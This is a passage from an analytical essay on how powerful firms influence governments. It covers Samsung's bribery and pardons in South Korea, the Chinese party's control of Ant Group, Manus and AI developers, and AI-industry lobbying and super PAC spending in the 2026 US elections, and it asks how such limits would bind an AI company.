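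Claims about GDP are the most misleading. The Korea Post's *Vice Chairman Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Group accompanies President Moon to Pyongyang* repeats the common claim that Samsung's revenue equals 17 per cent of GDP, but that figure is more than a decade old. Samsung Electronics alone had revenue of about 334 trillion won in 2025, equal to roughly an eighth of GDP. Neither figure is a share of GDP, because revenue includes the cost of what a company buys and the output of its factories abroad. If Samsung sells a phone for $500 after spending $300 on other companies' parts, it adds at most $200 to GDP.

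### Donations, jobs and advertising

In 1997 South Korea's intelligence agency secretly recorded a senior Samsung executive discussing giving money to presidential candidates and prosecutors with the publisher of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, who was the brother-in-law of Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee. When the recordings became public in 2005, the publisher, by then ambassador to Washington, resigned from that post. Prosecutors did not charge anyone from Samsung, but they charged a journalist who had reported on the tapes. Roh Hoe-chan, a member of parliament, lost his seat in 2013 for publishing the names of prosecutors mentioned in the recordings.

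Samsung also gave more than 30 billion won in illegal donations before the 2002 presidential election. Most of it went to the conservative Lee Hoi-chang, who was also the main candidate discussed on the tapes. The money may have bought Samsung goodwill in the conservative party, but Lee lost both elections. In 2004 parliament banned all corporate donations to politicians, so South Korea does not fit the model of a lobbying-heavy democracy, where such donations are legal.

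Kim Yong-chul, a former prosecutor who had run Samsung's legal department, said in 2007 that the group kept a secret fund in accounts under executives' names and used it to bribe prosecutors, judges and officials. A special prosecutor found about 4.5 trillion won of Lee Kun-hee's money hidden in such accounts, but accepted that it was inherited wealth and found too little evidence to charge anyone with bribery. He charged Lee with tax evasion and breach of trust instead.

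Kim's career was an example of another channel of influence, jobs for former officials. In 2005 the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy counted more than 200 former officials, lawyers, academics and journalists with ties to Samsung. If a job at the company after retirement would bring an official $1 million in extra pay, a one-in-five chance of getting it is worth $200,000 to him, even if nobody makes an illegal offer. The count cannot show how often such hopes changed a decision, because a large company also has ordinary reasons to hire people who understand tax or competition law. South Korea makes senior officials wait before they join companies they dealt with, and in 2015 it lengthened the wait from two years to three.

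Advertising gave Samsung a similar hold over newspapers. After two left-leaning papers, the Hankyoreh and the Kyunghyang Shinmun, covered Kim's allegations prominently, Samsung stopped advertising in them for about two years. In 2010 the Kyunghyang dropped a column critical of Lee Kun-hee, then apologised to readers and admitted it had worried about losing Samsung's money.

But this pressure did not silence the press. In 2006 the publisher of the news magazine Sisa Journal removed an article about Samsung while the issue was at the printers. Many of the magazine's reporters left and founded another, SisaIN, which was among the first to publish Kim's story.

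### The merger of 2015

After Lee Kun-hee had a heart attack in 2014, his son, Lee Jae-yong, had to secure control of the group. Lee Jae-yong owned about 23 per cent of Cheil Industries, whose businesses included clothing and a theme park. He owned no shares in Samsung C&T, a builder and trading company, but C&T held about 4 per cent of Samsung Electronics. If Cheil absorbed C&T, those shares would belong to a company he controlled.

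The merger terms gave C&T's shareholders 0.35 of a Cheil share for each of their own. If both companies had 100 shares and Lee owned 23 of Cheil's, the merged company would have 135 shares and he would own 17 per cent of it. A one-for-one exchange would have produced 200 shares and left him with only 11.5 per cent. A lower valuation of C&T therefore gave Lee more of the merged company. He actually received about 16.5 per cent.

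Korean law based the ratio on recent share prices, so Samsung could not set it directly but could choose the date. Elliott, an American hedge fund that owned shares in C&T, argued that the terms were unfair to C&T's owners.

The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 69.5 per cent, with about 84 per cent of shares voting. The National Pension Service, which held 11.21 per cent of Samsung C&T (Ahn 2026, *Samsung C&T minority shareholders lose damages suit*), voted yes. If it had voted no and all other votes had stayed the same, support would have fallen to about 56 per cent. If it had abstained, support would have been about 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds.

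The fund had an arguable reason to vote yes, because it also owned shares in Cheil. But courts found that the health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, had pressed the fund's officials to approve the merger. Moon and the fund's chief investment officer each received two and a half years in prison.

President Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter, met Lee privately eight days after the vote and asked him to support equestrian sport, as she had the year before. In August 2015 Samsung signed a contract with a German company belonging to Choi Soon-sil, a friend of the president who held no public office. Samsung paid for horses for Choi's daughter and later gave money to a winter-sports centre linked to Choi's niece. The courts eventually counted about 8.6 billion won, or roughly $7.5 million, as bribes. Reuters' *South Korea's top court clears Samsung Chairman Lee* (2025) puts the merger at $8 billion,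 about a thousand times the value of the bribes.

These payments bought help with one company's succession rather than a new law, so they were closer to administrative corruption than to state capture, even though they involved the president. They also had an element of capture by the state. More than 50 companies gave about 77 billion won to two foundations that Choi influenced, and Samsung's lawyers argued that nobody could refuse a president. The courts did not accept this as a defence, but the companies' situation resembled that of Putin's "voluntary" donors.

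### Convictions, pardons and acquittals

In October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported on files from a tablet that Choi had used. The family of Lee Kun-hee's brother-in-law owned JTBC's parent group, but this tie did not protect Samsung from the resulting scandal. Huge crowds demanded Park's removal. According to a New York Times report quoted in KYC360's *Challenging the chaebol*, protesters chanted "Chaebol are accomplices!" and carried effigies of business leaders in prison uniforms. Parliament impeached Park that December, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

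A court sentenced Lee Jae-yong to five years in prison in August 2017. An appeals court reduced and suspended the sentence, freeing him in February 2018, but the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, and he returned to prison in January 2021. He served 18 months in all before his parole in August 2021, according to AP's *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025).

| Defendant | Verdict | Outcome |
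|---|---|---|
| Lee Kun-hee | Guilty in 1996 of bribing former president Roh Tae-woo | Suspended sentence; President Kim Young-sam pardoned him in 1997 |
| Lee Kun-hee | Guilty in 2008 of tax evasion, and in 2009 of breach of trust | Suspended sentences; President Lee Myung-bak pardoned him in December 2009 |
| Lee Jae-yong | Guilty in 2017 of bribing President Park Geun-hye | 18 months in prison; President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him in 2022 |
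| Lee Jae-yong | Not guilty in 2024 and 2025 of fraud over the merger | The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal in July 2025 |

In the last of these cases, prosecutors accused Lee of manipulating the market and falsifying accounts to take control of Samsung cheaply. The courts acquitted him and 13 others, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong Acquitted by Supreme Court of Unfair Merger Charges*. The acquittal did not overturn his bribery conviction. He could have bribed the president to help with the merger even if its terms were lawful.

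The same distinction explains two decisions in October 2026 that seem to conflict. On 28 October the government accepted an international tribunal's order to compensate Elliott (*Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case*, The Korea Times, 2026). *Korea loses Elliott arbitration again over Samsung merger* (Choi Yeon-jae, 2026) puts damages at $48.49 million and the total with interest and costs at about $113 million. According to Elliott, the tribunal concluded that the pension fund would have opposed the merger without unlawful government pressure.

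A day later, a Seoul court rejected a claim by small shareholders against Samsung C&T and Lee. It found no proof that anyone had manipulated the share price and did not accept that the merger served only to strengthen Lee's control. The tribunal had considered whether the government interfered with the vote, while the Seoul court considered whether the merger's purpose and terms were lawful. Taxpayers therefore compensated an American fund for a merger that helped Lee, and small Korean shareholders got nothing. The pension fund's claim against Lee is still before the courts.

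### Do the pardons show that the state depends on Samsung?

Three presidents pardoned the head of Samsung within 25 years. President Lee Myung-bak's government said that Lee Kun-hee, a member of the International Olympic Committee, could help South Korea win the 2018 Winter Olympics. President Yoon Suk-yeol's government said that Lee Jae-yong could help the economy through a crisis. If a court can convict a company's owner but the president always pardons him, the state seems unable to bear the consequences of punishing him.

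However, Samsung Electronics made a record profit in 2017, while Lee Jae-yong spent most of the year in jail. South Korea may depend on Samsung's factories and engineers, but it did not obviously depend on Lee being free. A longer absence might have delayed some large investments, but a president could have left him in prison without closing any production lines.

Presidents also pardoned people whose companies mattered much less than Samsung. The head of Lotte, best known for shops and sweets, received his pardon on the same day as Lee. Former presidents received pardons too. *Crony Capitalism* lists Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo among those who went to jail over corruption; both were pardoned in 1997, and Park Geun-hye was pardoned in 2021. South Korea is often lenient toward powerful people, so Samsung's size can explain only part of the leniency toward Lee.

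Lee Kun-hee's pardon may have been bought. Courts later convicted Lee Myung-bak of taking bribes from Samsung, which had paid the legal costs of a company he secretly controlled, and linked the payments to the pardon. Such a corrupt bargain could happen even if the economy depended on neither man. Lee Myung-bak went to prison, and Yoon pardoned him as well.

The public also sided with the Lees at times. AsiaGlobal Online describes widespread pride in the chaebol's success alongside anger at owners who act as if they were above the law. By 2022, polls showed that a large majority wanted Lee Jae-yong pardoned. A president who answers to voters had little reason to refuse, whether or not they were right about Lee's importance to the economy.

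The prosecutions are strong evidence that Samsung does not informally rule South Korea. A company that decided who stayed in office would not have let its heir go to prison twice or its most useful president lose office. Samsung also loses political fights. In July 2025, parliament extended company directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders, over the objections of business lobbies. The law makes it riskier for boards to approve a merger that benefits only the controlling family.

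South Korea's rule on insurers' shareholdings offers better evidence of state capture than the pardons do. An insurer may hold shares in its own group worth up to 3 per cent of its assets, but the rule values those shares at their purchase price. Samsung Life bought roughly half a billion Samsung Electronics shares for a little over 500 billion won. At the December 2026 price they are worth nearly 100 trillion won, far over the limit. Between 2014 and 2024, three bills that would have used market value lapsed in parliament. Samsung's influence may be the reason, but lawmakers also had reason to fear that forcing Samsung Life to sell so many shares would hurt other shareholders. Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require evidence that Samsung caused the bills to fail.

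Samsung is in the middle of the scale between absorption and informal rule. It gets many of the rules and favours it wants, but officials can still refuse it. Its protection seems strongest on technical matters such as insurance accounting, which few voters follow.

### Would the same limits bind an AI firm?

Prosecutors could put pressure on Samsung because one family wanted to keep control of it. The Lees owned too little of the group to be sure of keeping control, so they needed help with the succession and broke the law to get it. A firm with thousands of shareholders and a hired chief executive would not need such help, and if prosecutors jailed the chief executive, its board could appoint another. A founder with special voting shares would be more like the Lees, if he lived in the country and could not leave before his arrest.

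Samsung's main Korean chip plants cost tens of billions of dollars and would be useless in pieces, so Samsung cannot credibly threaten to move them. But it can build its next plant elsewhere, and it already makes chips in China and the United States. An AI firm's data centres are just as fixed, but its models are files, and a 2-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to copy abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The firm would still need chips and electricity there to run the model, and its engineers might not want to follow. A government could therefore slow the firm's departure more effectively by controlling chips than by guarding the files.

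Samsung also has less power over the daily work of government than its size suggests. If it stopped exporting memory chips tomorrow, tax revenue and share prices would fall, but ministries could still pay pensions and the police could still make arrests. Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, accounted for the same share of exports and also ran the pension payments. Prosecutors might hesitate to search its offices for fear of disrupting that week's payments, a concern they never had with Samsung.

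Elections would also constrain an AI firm of this size, but only on matters that voters knew and cared about. Park lost office because a broadcaster found the tablet, prosecutors traced the payments and crowds kept protesting. None of this depended on Samsung's products. If reporters, investigators and protesters all relied on Halden's AI, the company might learn of an inquiry early or make it harder to pursue. That risk would be smaller if they could use a rival's system or work without AI.

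## China: how a ruling party controls its technology firms

South Korean prosecutors could act against Samsung's owners only after the owners had broken the law, but the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to wait for an offence. It controls the courts and regulators, has members inside most large companies, and can stop an executive from leaving the country. China also has some of the world's strongest private technology companies, so it is a good test of whether a single-party state can control such firms without owning them.

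### From appointments to computing power

The party's oldest means of control is its power to appoint executives. Its Organization Department chooses the heads of the largest state companies. In November 2004 it moved the heads of three competing telephone operators into one another's jobs. An executive whose next job depends on the party has little reason to turn his company into a power base. Founders of private companies don't owe their jobs to the party, so it controls them by other means.

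One means of control is the party cell, a branch that party rules require wherever at least three members work. Company law obliges firms to accommodate it. By the official count, 73 per cent of private firms had a party organisation in 2017. In a state company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. The branch in a private firm usually has no such right and may do little beyond recruitment and study sessions, but its members can report on the firm to the party.

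The state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to name one of its three directors, a right that a stake of that size would not normally carry.

Developers must also register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft would let foreigners use Chinese models online but would regulate the transfer of the models themselves, with automatic licences for open releases. Days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them abroad.

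Finally, the state is a large customer and a growing supplier of computing power. The Cairo Review reports that the government is pressing state-owned companies to build more computing capacity. The current five-year plan provides for public purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and direct their use. American export controls make the state's share of computing power more valuable because they keep advanced chips scarce in China.

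Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, were based in Shanghai and refused a request from the police. The state could put pressure on Halden without taking it to court or buying its shares. The regulator could delay the registration of its next model, a state data centre could decline to renew its lease, and ministries could buy from a competitor.

### Jack Ma and Ant Group

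Ant Group runs the payments app Alipay and grew out of Alibaba, the online shopping company founded by Jack Ma. It also arranged loans to consumers and small businesses, mostly with banks' money. Around 2015 the central bank tried to regulate its payments and wealth-management business. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) reports that Ma could not reach agreement with central bank officials and lobbied the central government instead, and that the central bank then dropped its plans. Ant denied that he had bypassed anyone. If the report is right, a private company stopped its regulator from imposing a rule that mattered to it.

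In October 2020 Ant was about to raise $37 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that regulation was stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality". Senior regulators were due to attend, and people close to Ma had urged him to soften the speech.

Officials began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how it encouraged poor and young people to build up debt. A report on the public's reaction to the speech went to President Xi Jinping and other leaders, who asked for a thorough investigation. On Monday 2 November regulators published draft rules for online lenders, and four agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to start.

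The draft rules alone threatened Ant's business. They would have required an online lender to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank, and Ant had kept on its own books only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged. The same money would have supported about one-fifteenth as much joint lending. Ant's lending division brought in nearly 40 per cent of its revenue.

The speech may have mattered less than this sequence suggests. Regulators had wanted to restrain Ant for years, and they had a reasonable case, because banks carried most of the risk on loans Ant had arranged. But half of the dozen anonymous sources whom Zhai and colleagues interviewed said the speech had triggered the escalation.

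In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company, supervised by the central bank and subject to capital requirements similar to a bank's, according to Caixin's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021). Ant also had to open its payments app to competitors and stop steering people from payments into loans. The same month, the competition authority fined Alibaba a record 18 billion yuan. TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023) reports that at the end of 2022 regulators approved a plan to raise $1.5 billion for Ant's consumer-lending unit, which made a company owned by the city of Hangzhou the unit's second-largest shareholder.

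Ma then gave up control of Ant. Two partnerships owned more than half of it, and an agreement let Ma decide how both of them voted. Alibaba Group's *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders’ Voting Structure* (2023) explains that he ended the agreement and that each partnership came under a separate managing company with five equal owners. Ma was one of the ten owners. His share of the votes fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent, but he kept his economic interest in Ant.

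In July 2023 the central bank closed the case with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan, or $984 million. This was less than Ant had earned in a single recent quarter (Chen and Liu 2023, *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*). The restructuring cost Ant's owners far more. Investors had valued Ant at $280 billion before the offering, and in a share buyback that July it valued itself at about $79 billion.

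Unlike Yukos, which the Russian state destroyed, Ant stayed mostly in private hands and kept its own managers. But the state decided how much Ant could lend and how it organised its business, and in effect ended its founder's control, so Ant moved a long way toward absorption. The party found that this had drawbacks. By early 2023 the economy was weak, and the government persuaded Ma, who had been living abroad, to come back as a sign that it supported private business.

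### Manus and the limits on travel

The founders of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, started their company in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 they moved it out of China, making it a Singapore company and laying off staff in China. In December Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry into Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. By March the authorities had summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing*. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Meta said the deal had complied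 with the law, but in June it cut Manus off from its data systems. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operations, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Tech Brew doubted that Beijing could legally block the sale of a company based in Singapore. Beijing may not have needed legal authority, because it had power over the founders. Meta also had business to protect, since advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a ninth of its revenue. It is unclear whether Beijing's power over the founders or Meta's revenue from China mattered more.

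The party has since tightened its control over people's travel. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". An analyst quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials can define such offences vaguely. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that close relatives of some executives at AI and chip companies now need permission for even short trips abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarises the report and adds that the government had been restricting travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders don't know how many people the limits cover, though the sources expected the list to grow.

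By keeping engineers in the country, the limits close off the escape abroad that Yukos lacked and an AI firm might otherwise have had.

### What police contracts did for firms and for the party

Cooperation with the party can also be profitable. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *AI-tocracy* by combining records of 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government purchasing contracts, and the software registered by 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 of the contracts with these firms. One contract, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, called for a system that could recognise at least 30 million people.

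Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. In a typical prefecture, an area about the size of a large city and its surroundings, about 18 extra incidents of unrest in one quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts.

Another factor, such as a local economic boom, might have increased both unrest and police budgets, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether people in one city protest too, but it gives the police little other reason to buy software. Unrest predicted in this way had an even larger effect on purchases.

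They used the weather again to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that favoured protest led to more unrest, but the effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated more facial-recognition AI (by one standard deviation). The effect fell by at least half where they had also bought more cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run cities. However, the estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual level.

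The firms benefited as well. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because a police contract brings data as well as money, and a firm can use what it learns from training software on police video to make products for shops. Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

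Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime and the firms strengthened each other. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Product counts are also a poor measure of quality. The state had more power than the firms because a police department that fell out with one supplier could choose from thousands of others. The firms therefore gained revenue but not much influence over the state.

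### Why Beijing steers instead of nationalising

With this much power, the party could presumably nationalise its AI developers, an idea some American politicians have raised for their own. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to, because its current approach, which the article calls "state steering", already gets it most of what it wants, and that it would lose a good deal by trying. Leading developers depend on elite engineers, commercial customers, contact with researchers abroad and the freedom to try things quickly. A nationalised lab might lose its best people and spend its time reporting to officials, and could then fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

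It lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One lab or model becomes indispensable, and its owners resist the state's guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious accident or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing power.
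- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power because labs use data centres, cloud services or capital structures abroad.

Even then, according to the article, the government would be expected to tighten licensing, compel companies to give it access and issue direct instructions before any formal seizure. This is one analyst's judgement, but the Manus case is consistent with it. The founders had put their company under foreign ownership, which is close to the last condition, and Beijing reversed the sale without seizing the company.

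Under this approach, the state could steer firms so heavily that it does the same damage as nationalising them. Bloomberg's report suggests that the travel limits could make ambitious researchers choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Those who chose to leave would do so before the state had noticed them.

### Business interests inside the party

The party's control looks weaker in ministries and provinces. The National Energy Administration had just over 100 staff when the government set it up in 2008. The largest company it dealt with, China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), had more than a million employees and a chief with the rank of vice-minister. Oil companies also supplied many members of the committee that set fuel standards, and China was slow to require cleaner diesel. The state owns these companies, so this was not state capture in the strict sense,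 but a private AI firm could gain influence in the same way, by supplying the experts that a small agency lacks.

Zhou Yongkang, a former head of CNPC, rose to the party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, where he oversaw the police and courts from 2007 to 2012. Several of his colleagues from the oil industry rose with him.

Private companies also found patrons. Ting Chen and James Kung's *Busting the "Princelings"* (2019) examined more than a million land sales by local governments. Companies linked to members of the Politburo paid 55 to 60 per cent less than others for comparable land, and provincial party secretaries who gave such discounts were more likely to be promoted. The discounts shrank by about 40 per cent in provinces where Xi had sent inspectors or installed a new secretary.

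Some officials owned part of the businesses they regulated. When the central government ordered officials to give up their stakes in coal mines in 2005, several thousand admitted to having them. Ant may have had similar hidden owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021 that a government investigation had traced some of Ant's shares, through layers of investment firms, to people connected with political families that could challenge Xi. If so, halting the offering also kept a fortune from his rivals.

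Local governments have their own reasons to look after a large company. In 2023, after Ma had given up control, the party chief of Hangzhou praised Ant for following the party's leadership and told city departments to solve the problems the company raised. The city collects taxes from Ant and now owns part of a subsidiary, which helps explain its support but also makes it a poor judge of whether Ant is lending too much.

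The party also depends on private labs for skills it lacks. Officials can order a developer to hand over a model, but they may need the developer's engineers to tell them what it can do, how dangerous it is and whether a proposed safety test makes sense. Agenda-setting, the channel American experts mentioned most often to Wei and colleagues, needs no elections or campaign money, so it could work in Beijing as well as in Washington.

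### Why the result was factions

These business interests all worked through particular officials, which limited how far they could go. An oil executive or a property developer needed a patron, and the party decided who held the patron's post. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. Several of his associates from the oil industry also went to prison, while CNPC carried on under new managers. A businessman who loses his patron cannot put another official in the post, found a party of his own or call on the police. The connection also makes the patron more vulnerable, because his rivals can use it against him.

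Business money in China has tended to strengthen one group of officials against another. To rule informally, a firm would need something that every group in the party wanted and nobody else could supply. China's oil companies lacked this because the party could replace their managers and keep the oil.

Chinese AI developers are not yet in that position either. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax compete with one another. They have also released many of their models openly, so a state company can run a copy without the developer's help, and the party would need the developer only to build the next model.

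That could change if one lab pulled far ahead and stopped releasing its models. The party would then have a strong reason to take over the lab, but its leaders would first have to agree on who should control it. They might not agree during a struggle to succeed Xi, who turned 73 in 2026. Each contender would fear that the lab might help a rival, and might offer its owners more freedom than a united party would.

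## The United States: AI money in elections and lobbying

An American company can openly spend money to gain political influence, while a Chinese businessman needs a patron in the party. AI companies and their investors first spent heavily on congressional elections in 2026, so those elections are an early test of how much their money can influence politics in a democracy with heavy lobbying.

### The legal channels

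Companies that lobby lawmakers and officials must report every quarter how much they spend and on which subjects. They cannot give their own money to candidates for Congress, and in 2026 an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. But since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies and individuals have been able to give any amount to a super PAC, a group that can spend without limit on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

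Super PACs must name their donors, but many politically active nonprofits need not, so donors can stay anonymous by giving to those instead. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign-finance law, covers both kinds of giving in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The spending is sometimes hard to follow too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation that found the largest AI network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

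Companies also hire people who have worked in government. According to Legis1, one of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists had worked in the House of Representatives for three and a half years. Such ties can become a liability when a different party takes power. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that a White House adviser accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to lobby for the previous administration's AI policy.

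### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though some of its lobbying has little to do with AI.

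The specialist AI developers are still small lobbyists. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave it urgent reasons to seek political support in Washington. It could spend a hundred times as much on lobbying and still use only about 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

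Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports a much larger figure for 2025, almost $130 million. That figure covers what all clients paid Washington lobbyists for AI-related work, including companies that only use AI or worry about it.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife have also given large sums.

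A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and campaigns for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use the $20 million for other work and spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

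Both networks have a Republican arm and a Democratic arm. Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones. The advertisements are often about something other than AI. The Texas Tribune describes one, paid for by Leading the Future's Republican arm, that praised a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

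Alex Bores, a New York state legislator whom the network tried to defeat, told NOTUS that $100 million was in some sense just a venture capital investment for its donors. If a federal law overriding state laws would be worth $50 billion to AI investors, and spending $100 million raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $500 million, five times the cost.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

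Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Fortune (2026) puts the spending for him at $19 million because it also counts other pro-safety groups.

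Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. It is hard to know how much either network changed the result, because several candidates were competing and voters had many other reasons to choose between them.

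### November 2026

The networks became more cautious after New York. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

The competitive race it spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs backed the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote, possibly before some late reports had come in.

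On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how anger about data centres also helped Democratic candidates, who won control of both houses of Congress.

The pro-regulation side had some successes. In Colorado, a Democrat unseated a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on a Republican in her primary, and a group of workers and activists spent $612,000 against her before she lost the general election. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, so many of these races might have ended the same way without any AI money. Even Graham's defeat in a usually safe Republican state may be due more to a national swing than to her backers.

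### Why the totals differ

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, with more than a quarter going to the New York primary. Other reported totals are up to three times as large. For example, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The figures are compatible because they measure different things, such as money spent and money raised.

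| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending in the primaries by Leading the Future and Public First only | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending on races for Congress by all AI super PACs, as reported by 3 November 2026 | White |
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026, spent or not | Axios |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and undisclosed-money groups | Campaign Legal Center |
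| $250 million | Spending on races for Congress by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

All of these totals are incomplete. The $79 million leaves out state elections, where AI super PACs on both sides were also active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). For example, Leading the Future funded a group supporting a candidate for governor of Florida. The states write most American AI law, so some of that money may have been better targeted than the money spent on Congress.

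### How money can work without winning

A super PAC can easily build an impressive record by backing favourites. After the New York primary, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. The cryptocurrency groups claimed similar success in November. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

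Losing a close race is weak evidence that money has no effect, since the candidate might have lost by more without it. Experiments in which campaigns contact a random subset of voters provide better evidence. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of these in 2018 and estimated that the average effect on vote choice in general elections was about zero. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and doorstep visits, so the estimate is less informative about television. Kalla and Broockman expected persuasion to work better in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party, and the AI networks spent most of their money there.

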